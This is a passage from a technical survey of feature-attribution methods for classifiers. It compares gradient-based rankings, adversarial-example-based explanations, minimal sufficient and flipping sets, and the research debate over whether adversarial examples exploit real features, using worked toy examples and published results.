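Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on a prompt containing worked examples of how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They deleted pieces of the examples, ran the model again after each deletion, and kept the deletion only if the output stayed the same. On average, they could delete 65.3% of the characters, and what remained was mostly labels, conditions and logical expressions. This makes more sense than "did", perhaps because the model had to reproduce several exact expressions rather than one answer. But the share they could delete ranged from 38.4% to 87.3%, depending on the model and its settings, so even here the necessary part of a prompt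 differs between models.

### Recomputing attributions

*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) works in the opposite direction, starting from a baseline and restoring the input's features. It computes integrated gradients and sets the highest-scoring features in the baseline to their values in the input. It then computes new scores for the remaining features and repeats.

Recomputing the gradient after each step helps with redundant features. Axiotis and colleagues prove that if several features are interchangeable, so that only the largest of them affects the output, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them all the same score. Copies of one feature can therefore fill the top of the ranking. Once Greedy PIG has selected one copy, the others score 0, so features that add something new can rank above them.

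For the app (1,1,1) and a baseline of (0,0,0), integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. If Greedy PIG selects one feature per round, it takes x1 first. x2 and x3 then score 1/2 each, and once x2 is selected, x3 scores 0. The final scores of 2/3, 1/2 and 0 add up to 7/6, although f rises by only 1, so the method loses completeness when it recomputes the gradients. A reader could also mistakenly conclude from the 0 that the detector ignores x3. Axiotis and colleagues say their method aims to pick out a small number of features and doesn't suit someone who wants to find all the redundant ones.

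Greedy PIG was tested on 1,466 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the highest-ranked features and turning the rest grey. The probability of the original label was then plotted against the number of features kept. The area under this curve, which can be at most 1, was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for ordinary integrated gradients. In a picture of a tabby cat, keeping the top 15,000 of about 150,000 features gave "tabby" a probability of 0.997 with Greedy PIG and 0.00003 with integrated gradients.

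The gap is very large, but the test measures what Greedy PIG tries to maximise. A mostly grey image is also unlike the photographs the network was trained on, and searching for values that raise one class's probability is similar to an adversarial attack. Axiotis and colleagues note that when the network has low confidence in its prediction for the full image, the selected features can raise that confidence considerably. Those features would then produce the label without explaining the original, uncertain prediction. Their remedy is to select features that reproduce the probabilities of all the classes.

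Two other tests are less circular and show smaller gains. In the first, Axiotis and colleagues joined four photographs into a grid and checked whether most of the top 15,000 attribution values for a class fell on the photograph of that class. Greedy PIG succeeded 83% of the time and integrated gradients 66%, though the test used only 25 grids. In the second, they trained new models on the 30 features that each method ranked highest in an advertising dataset. The loss was 0.451 with Greedy PIG's features and 0.453 with those from integrated gradients.

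Recomputing the gradient doesn't have to increase the total number of gradients. In the photograph test, integrated gradients used 2,000 steps, and Greedy PIG used the same number in 100 rounds of 20. But the rounds can't run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. Ranking a whole image in 100 rounds also means selecting about 1,500 values at a time, so the method misses interactions among values selected together. Selecting them one by one, with 20 steps each, would take about 3 million gradients. *Less is More* (2025), which selects regions of an image by testing them directly, reduces the computation it needs by building the ranking from both the top and the bottom.

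### Credit depends on the order

Recomputed scores depend on which features have already changed. If we remove x2 and then x3 from the app (1,1,1), the first removal has no effect and the second lowers f by 1, so x3 gets all the credit. If we start from (1,0,0) and add x2 and then x3, x2 gets all the credit. Both calculations are exact, but they rank x2 and x3 in opposite orders.

Shapley values deal with this by averaging a feature's effect over every possible order. With x1 fixed at 1, x2 and x3 would each get 1/2. This split is fair, but it doesn't show that either feature is enough on its own. *MinShap* (2026) argues that how much a feature contributes is a separate question from whether it is redundant once all the others are available. Here x2 contributes 1/2 on average but is completely redundant when x3 is present.

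The effect of order can show how features interact. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in many random orders and compares what each feature contributes when added before another and when added after it. If two features are redundant, only the one added first contributes, as with x2 and x3 when x1 is 1. If they work only in combination, each contributes mainly when added second, as with x1 and x2 when x3 is 0. A single attack path follows only one order, so it can't distinguish a feature that matters by itself from one that matters only because of earlier changes.

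## Can the smallest successful change measure importance?

A successful attack shows that changing certain features by certain amounts flips the classifier's label, even if the method for selecting those features is poor. So perhaps we should measure importance with the adversarial example itself instead of the gradient. A set of features would then matter if a small change to those features alone flips the label.

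### The ranking depends on how we measure size

Suppose a classifier answers class 1 when the score 3p + 4q − 2 is positive. At p = q = 1 the score is 5, so an attacker has to lower it by 5 to reach the boundary between the classes. The smallest change that does this depends on what the attacker minimises:

| Quantity minimised | Change to p | Change to q |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change | −0.6 | −0.8 |
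| Largest change to any one feature | −0.714 | −0.714 |
| Total of the changes, ignoring signs | 0 | −1.25 |
| Number of features changed | −1.667 (or 0) | 0 (or −1.25) |

Lowering p by one unit reduces the score by 3, and lowering q by one unit reduces it by 4. An attacker who minimises the total change therefore changes only q. An attacker who minimises the largest single change moves both features equally, because moving p as far as q doesn't increase the largest change. An attacker who minimises the Euclidean length of the change splits it between p and q in proportion to their weights, because moving only one feature far enough would make the length greater. An attacker who minimises the number of features changed can use either p or q.

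For the same classifier and input, q is somewhat more important than p, exactly as important, or the only feature that matters, depending on how we measure the size of the change. The Euclidean measure gives the same ranking as the gradient, because for a linear score the smallest Euclidean change always points directly opposite the weights. The adversarial example adds the distance to the boundary. For the three measures, this distance is 5 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights (5/5 = 1), by their sum (5/7), and by the largest of them (5/4), respectively.

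The ranking also depends on the units. If one unit of q counts as twice as large a change as one unit of p, the smallest Euclidean change becomes −1.15 in p and −0.38 in q, so p ranks first.

### Distance to a different label

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, choose one distance measure and ask how far away the nearest label flip is when only some features may change. For a set of features S, they define

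Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different label and δ is zero outside S

They then test a proposed set of relevant features in two ways. The distance needed to flip the label should be low when only those features can change, and high when they stay fixed and all the others can change.

Robustness-S uses small changes because removing a feature requires a baseline. A black pixel is already at a black baseline, so integrated gradients and several similar methods give it a score of exactly 0, even if it belongs to a black dog that the classifier has recognised. Robustness-S needs a distance measure instead of a baseline.

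In the malware detector f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3), an app with all three permissions is at (1,1,1). Lowering x1 alone flips its label at a distance of 0.5. Lowering x2 or x3 alone never flips it, but lowering both by 0.707 does, at a Euclidean distance of 1. The definition therefore shows that x2 and x3 matter as a pair, which the gradient misses because it is zero for both features at this point.

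Finding the exact size of the smallest successful change for a neural network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Hsieh and colleagues therefore estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. The estimate can be too large but not too small, because PGD may miss a smaller successful change. If PGD started exactly at (1,1,1) and could change only x2 and x3, it would get stuck just as JSMA does.

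Hsieh and colleagues also search for the set of features that does best on one of these tests. Adding the best single feature at each step has the same problem with pairs. Their method, Greedy-AS, therefore scores each feature by how much it helps on average when added together with a random group of the other unchosen features. It estimates these averages from 5,000 random groups, adds the top-scoring 5% of features, and repeats.

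To compare rankings on 100 inputs per dataset, they increased the relevant set from 5% to 45% of the features and computed the area under the curve of distances. The SHAP method in this table estimates Shapley values.

| Ranking | MNIST, other features change (higher is better) | MNIST, relevant features change (lower is better) | ImageNet, other features change (higher is better) | ImageNet, relevant features change (lower is better) |
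|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Best single feature each time | 83.6 | 171.6 | 21.2 | 58.5 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Random | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Greedy-AS scores best, as expected, because it optimises the measure being tested. Its large lead over the search that adds single features suggests that combinations matter a lot in these networks. The plain gradient does surprisingly well, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to its not using a baseline. Their test may also favour the gradient, because they measure distance by Euclidean length, for which the gradient ranks features correctly whenever the score is close to linear, and they estimate that distance with an attack that follows gradients.

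A different test replaces the top-ranked features with random values and measures how the output falls. Greedy-AS was the best method on MNIST but did clearly worse than SHAP on ImageNet (219.5 against 143.3, where lower is better). Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP had picked out adversarial artefacts, pixels that are easy to exploit but have no meaning for a person. They may be right, but the same suspicion applies at least as strongly to Greedy-AS, because it looks for the features most open to attack.

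Unlike methods with a black baseline, Greedy-AS does mark black areas of a handwritten 7 where white strokes would turn it into a different digit. When the researchers asked only for changes that lead to a 9, it marked the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop. When they asked for a 2, it marked the lower right, where a 2 has its base.

### Explanations built from attacks

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, train a neural network g to produce the smallest label-flipping change for any input, so that nobody has to run a new search each time. Since the classifier being explained may not have usable derivatives, they first train a second network, s, to imitate it. They then train g to minimise, over all the training inputs,

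(error of s(x + g(x)) when the correct answer is the opposite label) + λ × (penalty for the size of g(x))

where λ sets how strongly training favours small changes. If s is linear, g(x) points in the opposite direction to the weights, for the reason given above. FIMAP should therefore agree with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input. On a toy dataset with two features, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' explanations was 0.936, where 1 means the same direction. It rose to 0.964 without the tenth of points that had the smallest changes, which lie closest to the boundary. LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds for all of them.

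Agreement in two dimensions is not a hard test, and data that mixes numbers and categories again raises the question of how to measure the size of a change. On census records, FIMAP has to compare changes in age with changes in categories such as occupation or race. These have no natural common scale, so Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set the penalties by hand, with a weight of 2.0 for a change of category and 0.1 for numerical changes. Otherwise, FIMAP changed so many categories that the results were uninformative.

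In one example from Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, the classifier predicts that a Black man earns at most $50,000. FIMAP flips the prediction by changing his race to white, his age from 36 to 40.5, and his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7. They write that changing his race was sufficient, but because his age and hours changed too, the example doesn't show that changing his race was either sufficient or necessary. To find out, one would have to make each change separately and run the classifier again.

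Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, use an existing attack, PGD. They write that someone who can fool a model "certainly knows what the model may be thinking". They run 20 steps with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, which alters nearly every pixel a little, and keep the 15% of pixel values that the attack lowered most and the 15% it raised most. They divide the image into segments of similar colour and present the segments with the highest share of these pixels as the explanation. In their benchmark this took 6.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 35 for SHAP and 105 for LIME.

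To justify the 15% threshold, Rahnama and Tseng attacked only some of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. When the attack could change only the middle 70%, the network still labelled 88% of the photographs correctly. When it could change only the outer 30%, accuracy fell to 7%. The attack's success therefore depends mostly on the pixels it changes most. This doesn't show that those pixels matter for anything else, because a Euclidean PGD step moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative, so the outer 30% are roughly the pixels with the largest derivatives. If Rahnama and Tseng had limited the largest single change instead, most pixels would have moved by about the same amount, and the sizes of the changes would have given little basis for ranking them.

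Researchers still build maps this way. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers and face recognition, searches for a change to the image that produces a chosen output. It then takes the absolute value of the change at each pixel and blurs the result to make a heat map.

### The largest change that leaves the label alone

Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, turn the question round. They give every feature a range in which it may move and look for the widest ranges that never flip the label, even if all the features move at once. Features with narrow ranges are the important ones. If feature i may fall by u_i and rise by v_i, the problem is to

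maximise Σ_i (u_i + v_i), such that no combination of changes within the ranges flips the label

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for deep networks, so Hara and colleagues replace each output with its linear approximation at the input and cap every u_i and v_i at a small value (0.1 in their experiments). The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

For the score 3p + 4q − 2 at p = q = 1, raising either feature can't change the classification, so only the downward ranges matter, and they must satisfy 3u_p + 4u_q ≤ 5. Suppose we maximise the sum of these ranges with a cap of 1 on each. Lowering p reduces the score less than lowering q by the same amount, so p gets its full range of 1 and q gets the remaining 0.5. Only q is restricted, so it gets all the importance. With a cap of 0.7, both features get their full range and neither is important. If we instead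 maximised the product of the ranges without a cap, p would get 0.83 and q 0.63, a much smaller difference.

Redundant features also cause problems for this method. At (1,1,1), the widest exact ranges for the malware detector let x2 fall to 0, while x1 and x3 may each fall by only 0.29. Swapping the ranges of x2 and x3 gives an equally good solution, so chance determines which of the two looks irrelevant.

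Hara and colleagues tested their maps on 200 animal photographs with VGG16, a large convolutional network. They turned the lowest-scoring pixels grey and counted how often the label changed. With half the pixels grey, few labels changed, and fewer than with the gradient and other common methods. In a picture of a bear, their map covered the whole body, while the other maps highlighted the head. Part of the advantage may come from forcing all the pixels in each 8 × 8 patch to share a range, because larger intact patches probably help the network recognise an animal.

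### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

All of these methods return one answer where there may be several. Logic can describe the complete set of answers. For a given input, call a set of features sufficient if the label stays the same whenever those features keep their present values, whatever happens to the others. Call a set flipping if changing only its features can change the label. In both cases the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop working if any feature is taken out. (The literature calls them abductive and contrastive explanations.)

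Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that the family of minimal sufficient sets and the family of minimal flipping sets determine each other. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in that family.

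Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If a sufficient set and a flipping set had no feature in common, we could change the label by changing only the flipping set, even though holding the sufficient set fixed guarantees that the label can't change. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient, because the features outside it can't contain a flipping set and so no change to them can alter the label. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that any set that shares a feature with every sufficient set is a flipping set.

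For the malware detector, with every feature equal to 0 or 1, the sets are:

| App | Label | Gradient | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | (1,0,0) | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | (1,1,0) | {1,2} | {1}, {2} |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | (0,1,1) | {2,3} | {2}, {3} |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | (1,0,0) | {1} | {1} |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | (0,0,0) | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |

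At (1,1,1), a set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, so the minimal such sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. The minimal sets that hit both {1,2} and {1,3} are the original two, {1} and {2,3}.

The gradient picks out the flipping sets with a single member. It misses the pair {2,3} in the first row, and for the app with no permissions it is zero for every feature, even though every feature belongs to some minimal flipping set. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, by the theorem, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. Whether a feature matters at an input therefore has a yes-or-no answer. For example, x1 doesn't matter at (1,0,0), and x2 and x3 don't matter at (0,1,1).

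An attack that changes as few features as possible finds one of the smallest flipping sets. At (1,1,1) it finds {1}, and you can't tell from the result that {2,3} is also a flipping set. An attacker who couldn't change x1 would find {2,3} instead. The set {1} isn't sufficient, because x1 alone doesn't get an app flagged. You need all the minimal flipping sets, not just the smallest, to work out the sufficient sets.

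### Limiting the size of the change

These definitions let a feature take any value, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to the original. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes a version that considers only inputs within a chosen distance, and the theorem still holds. But the distance now affects which features matter. If each feature of 3p + 4q − 2 may move by at most r from p = q = 1, the sets are:

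| Limit r | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.714 | none | the empty set |
| Between 0.714 and 1.25 | {p, q} | {p}, {q} |
| Between 1.25 and 1.667 | {q} | {q} |
| Above 1.667 | {p}, {q} | {p, q} |

With a limit of 1, holding either feature fixed prevents the label from flipping, so both matter equally. With a limit of 1.5, p doesn't matter, because q can flip the label alone and p can't. With a limit of 2, p matters again. Even an exact method therefore requires choosing a distance, and a feature's importance can fall and then rise again as the limit grows.

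### What exact methods find

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a related result in an earlier paper, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. It concerns sets of feature values that guarantee a label for every input that has them. Any set that guarantees a label and any set that rules it out must share at least one feature to which they give different values. To demonstrate this, they trained small networks to distinguish black-and-white images of the digits 5 and 6. For one image of a 5, they allowed only a patch of 20 pixels to change. They found 20 minimal guarantees of the label 5, each consisting of a single black pixel, and only one way to rule it out, which was to make all 20 pixels white. The network behaves like the malware detector with 20 interchangeable permissions. Making 19 of the pixels white would leave the label at 5, so someone who tested the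 pixels one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal set for thousands of records in six tabular datasets. The classifiers were collections of small decision trees. Applicants in the German credit data had an average of 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal flipping sets, while loans in the Lending Club data averaged only 1.8 and 2.0. So the phrase "the features that the decision depends on" may be reasonable for the Lending Club data but quite misleading for the German credit data, where dozens of different lists would be equally correct.

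Small flipping sets can also expose something a classifier has learned. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. Changing one pixel could flip the label of a real 6, and some of the pixels that could do this were at the edge of the image. The fakes had a few grey pixels there, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had apparently learned to use this flaw. This example gives some support to reading importance from small changes, because the features that flipped the label were also informative in the data. The paper doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy without the edge pixels, which would have shown how much it relied on them.

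### How far exact explanations scale

For those tables, listing all the minimal sets took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per record. Neural networks are much harder, and according to *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024), exact tools could until recently explain only networks with a few tens of units.

The usual algorithm goes through the features one by one. At each step it runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to the next feature and those already released can flip the label. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm releases the feature, and otherwise it keeps the feature fixed. At (1,1,1), trying x2 before x3 releases x2 and leaves {1,3}, while trying x3 first leaves {1,2}. For networks, the order also affects the size of the final set and the search time. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME* (a different method from the one with the same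 name above), point out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires already knowing which features are important.

Their method releases features in groups. It isn't safe to do this by testing each feature separately, since x2 and x3 each pass the test at (1,1,1) but fail it together. Instead, they compute a cautious linear bound on how far each rival class could get ahead of the predicted one, and release a group A if

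max over rivals i of (b_i + Σ_{j in A} c_ij) ≤ 0

Here b_i is the bound on the rival's lead at the original input, which is negative if the bound is tight enough, and c_ij is the most that feature j could add to it within the permitted range. With this test, Boumazouza and colleagues produced the first explanations of this kind for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The sets are guaranteed to be sufficient within the chosen distance, but they may include unnecessary features because the bounds are conservative.

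*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) relaxes the definition in another way to handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units. On large networks a verifier often runs out of time, and earlier methods then keep the feature fixed as if it mattered. For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the resulting set of fixed pixels covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues separate the pixels for which they found a label flip from those the verifier couldn't settle. The first group covered only a small area, and together its pixels suggested a change into another digit.

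Other work makes the problem smaller. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller, simplified network and adds detail only where necessary, while ensuring that every set it finds is also sufficient for the original network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that a person could name, which leaves far fewer features to combine. As of 2026, researchers can compute a guaranteed sufficient set of pixels for a medium-sized image classifier, but usually not a minimal one. Computing the complete families that the theorem connects is still infeasible for networks of that size.

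### Errors and decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision, for example that an applicant would have got a loan with $500 more income. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are both found by searching for a small change that flips the label. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2022) distinguishes them by the true label, since an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual doesn't. Adversarial examples therefore seem to explain errors rather than decisions, which would make only counterfactuals useful to someone who wants to know why the model chose a label.

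In the loan example, the bank approves the application when the stated income is $500 higher. The new application is a counterfactual if the applicant's income really rose by that amount, and an attack if the applicant merely typed in the higher figure. The model receives the same numbers and does the same calculation in both cases, so nothing computed from the model alone could distinguish them. Both changes are therefore equally good evidence of how the model's output depends on its input.

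The difference matters for drawing conclusions about the world. Removing the address-book permission from the app (1,1,1) flips the label, and the new app really is harmless, so the change reveals a rule that the detector has got right. If an invisible change switches the label of an image from vehicle to ostrich, the output also depends on those pixels, but we learn nothing from the change about what distinguishes vehicles from ostriches. Telling these cases apart requires the true label of the changed input, which may not exist if the input is unlike any in the data. In one of FIMAP's examples, the predicted income of a 32-year-old woman rises above $50,000 when her record is changed to that of a 39.8-year-old man with four years less education, and it is hard to say whether that prediction would be an error.

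In practice the two searches also tend to measure distance differently. An attacker usually wants a change that nobody notices, which favours tiny changes to many pixels, while an applicant wants a short list of things to do. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues describe counterfactuals as adversarial examples that must also be feasible and plausible. Those requirements make the answer more useful to the applicant, but they don't make it complete. Hsieh and colleagues note that the closest counterfactual can leave out features that are sufficient for the current prediction. For (1,1,1), the closest counterfactual only removes access to the address book. It leaves out text messages and the internet, even though the detector would not have flagged the app without at least one of them.

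## Do attacks exploit the features the model normally uses?

There are two possible reasons why an invisible change to a picture of a vehicle makes a classifier label it as an ostrich. The change may add a faint pattern, found in pictures of ostriches, that people don't notice but the classifier normally uses to recognize ostriches. Or the pattern may have nothing to do with ostriches, and the classifier responds to it only because of how its weights happened to turn out.

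Attacks sometimes exploit the features the model normally uses, but not always. The attacks on network records often switched a connection's service to IRC, which was mostly benign in the training data, so they exploited a real pattern. However, the attacker who raises a in the score 5a + b exploits a feature that never decides a label in the data.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested the first explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its adversarial examples to build a new training set:

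1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Use PGD to make the classifier give the image the target label, with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the change (pixel values run from 0 to 1).
3. Add the altered image to the new training set, with the target as its label.

They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The targets were chosen in two ways, at random or by a fixed rule. With random targets, what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label. The fixed rule gives every class the label of the next class, so all the dogs are labelled "frog". Under this rule, a new classifier could fit its training labels perfectly by recognising dogs in the usual way and calling them frogs, but it would get every dog in the test set wrong.

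| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine groups of animals from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11% accuracy. Under the fixed rule, no picture labelled "dog" showed a dog, so the new classifier must have learned to recognise dogs from the small changes that PGD made to other pictures. Those changes could teach it to recognise real dogs only if real pictures of dogs contain similar patterns. The first classifier evidently responds to these patterns too, because PGD found them by following its gradients.

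This is strong evidence that the fragile patterns are real, but it doesn't measure how much a standard classifier relies on them. Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives a rough idea. They altered the training images to keep mainly the patterns that a robust model uses, then trained a classifier on them in the standard way. It labelled 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, about ten points fewer than a classifier trained on the original images. Under a weak attack, it got 48.2% right, while the classifier trained on the original images got 4.5%. Because the experiment compares two separately trained models, the ten-point difference doesn't measure how much either one relies on the fragile patterns.

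Two replies in the online journal *Distill* offered other explanations for the accuracy on relabelled images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that PGD also adds faint traces of the patterns that robust models use. With random targets, these traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. They are a less likely explanation under the fixed rule, because the visible content of each image contains much stronger patterns of the same kind, which would lead a model to the wrong class.

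Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on the original test set. He argues that the experiment with adversarial examples is a special case of learning from errors. If so, some of the new classifier's accuracy may come from information the wrong labels contain about the first classifier, rather than from patterns in the altered pixels.

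### A pattern is not a pixel

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function that turns a whole input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They call such a function f useful if it is correlated with the correct label y, which is 1 or −1:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

They call a function robust if its correlation with the correct label remains after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. The fragile patterns are the functions that are useful but not robust.

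A classifier can rely heavily on a pattern without relying noticeably on any one pixel. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01 above or below 0.5, depending on the class and the position, with independent random noise added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier that used one value would be right 51.6% of the time, while one that added up all 3,072 with the right signs would be right 98.7% of the time. Changing every value by 0.02 is enough to replace one class's pattern with the other's.

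In this example, every value has a derivative of the same size, so the gradient doesn't rank any value above another. Scrambling any single value would lower the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, but scrambling all of them would reduce it to chance. The experiments on relabelled images therefore don't show that the pixels an attack changed most are the ones the classifier relies on most. PGD with a Euclidean limit changes nearly every pixel, and Ilyas and colleagues tested only the whole change.

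### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't contain useful patterns. He attacked one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, had to keep giving the correct label. At each step the attack reduced

loss of the attacked network on the target label + average loss of the ten others on the correct label

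If a pattern really indicates the target class, the other networks have probably learned it too, so adding it would increase the second term. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples.

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Classifier trained on the examples: gives test images the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
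| Classifier trained on the examples: gives test images the next class's label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

PGD and Nakkiran's attack both almost always fooled the network they were aimed at, within the same size limit. But when a new classifier was trained on Nakkiran's examples, in which dogs altered to be classified as frogs were labeled as frogs, it learned almost entirely from what the images visibly showed, so it called most dogs frogs. He concludes that whether an attack exploits real patterns depends on how it searches, because PGD finds them but many other perturbations fool the network without them.

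He also gives an example in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. If a deep network is trained until it fits even the wrong labels, its predictions change for almost every test image when the pixels change by 0.01. The network is robust if training stops after one pass through the data, so the weakness comes from memorising the wrong labels.

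In a reply printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples are accidents that don't come from useful patterns, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They think his result supports a link between useful patterns and transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. They had already found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

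None of these experiments used JSMA. Like PGD, it follows one network's gradients and does nothing to avoid patterns that other networks share, so its changes probably include both real patterns and accidents of that network. But JSMA changes only a few pixels, so its changes may include less of any pattern spread across the whole image.

### Are the patterns useful to other kinds of model?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful pattern should help under several training methods. They used another kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues' paper. Each image started as an unrelated picture, which was adjusted until a standard classifier's internal values matched its values for a second picture, and was then given the second picture's label. The image should contain the second picture's fragile patterns but looks more like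 the first.

Supervised training, which uses labels, worked well on these images. Li and colleagues also tried three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning (recognising altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. After each, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.307 for the fragile patterns and 0.791 for the patterns that a robust model uses.

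Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to a training method.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the fragile patterns. Training without labels doesn't favor learning a faint pattern over the unrelated picture that fills the rest of the image, so a low score could mean that the method didn't learn the pattern, not that the pattern carries no information. A particular supervised classifier may also rely on a shortcut that works only for supervised classifiers, so whether a diffusion model could use the same pattern doesn't matter much for finding out what that classifier relies on.

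### Patterns that share space

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more patterns than it has dimensions. A layer with two units can represent two patterns as perpendicular directions, so changing one doesn't affect the other. If it has to represent four, some directions must overlap, and changing one pattern also changes how strongly the network detects others, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more patterns, but its conclusions about how much this explains in practice were tentative.

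For example, suppose an input has four features, e1 to e4, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network compresses them into two numbers:

h1 = e1 − e3 and h2 = e2 − e4

The network uses h1, h2, −h1 and −h2 as the logits for the four classes. This works well when most of the evidence values are zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the first two logits are 0.5 and 0.2, and the network correctly chooses class 1.

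An attacker who wants class 2 has to raise h2 − h1, which equals e2 − e4 − e1 + e3. All four derivatives have the same size, so the best Euclidean attack changes all four features by the same amount. Changing each by 0.08 gives (0.52, 0.48, 0.18, 0.12), with logits of 0.34 for class 1 and 0.36 for class 2. The label flips even though class 1 still has the most evidence. Two of the changed features, e3 and e4, are not evidence for class 1 or class 2.

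*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied larger networks of this kind. The best attack, derived from the directions in which the network stored the classes, had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attack PGD found. When the network had one dimension per class, so that the classes didn't have to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange the classes the same way.

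Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they measured how strongly the change to the image pushed the network towards each uninvolved class, and compared this with what the overlap between classes predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network labelled only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, while the ten-dimensional one labelled 89.3% correctly. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 with the weakest weight decay tested and 0.79 with the strongest. Overlap between classes explains attacks well when the network has very little space to represent the classes, but it seems to explain little about attacks on a more ordinary network. These measurements cover only the last layer, and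 interference may also arise earlier. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

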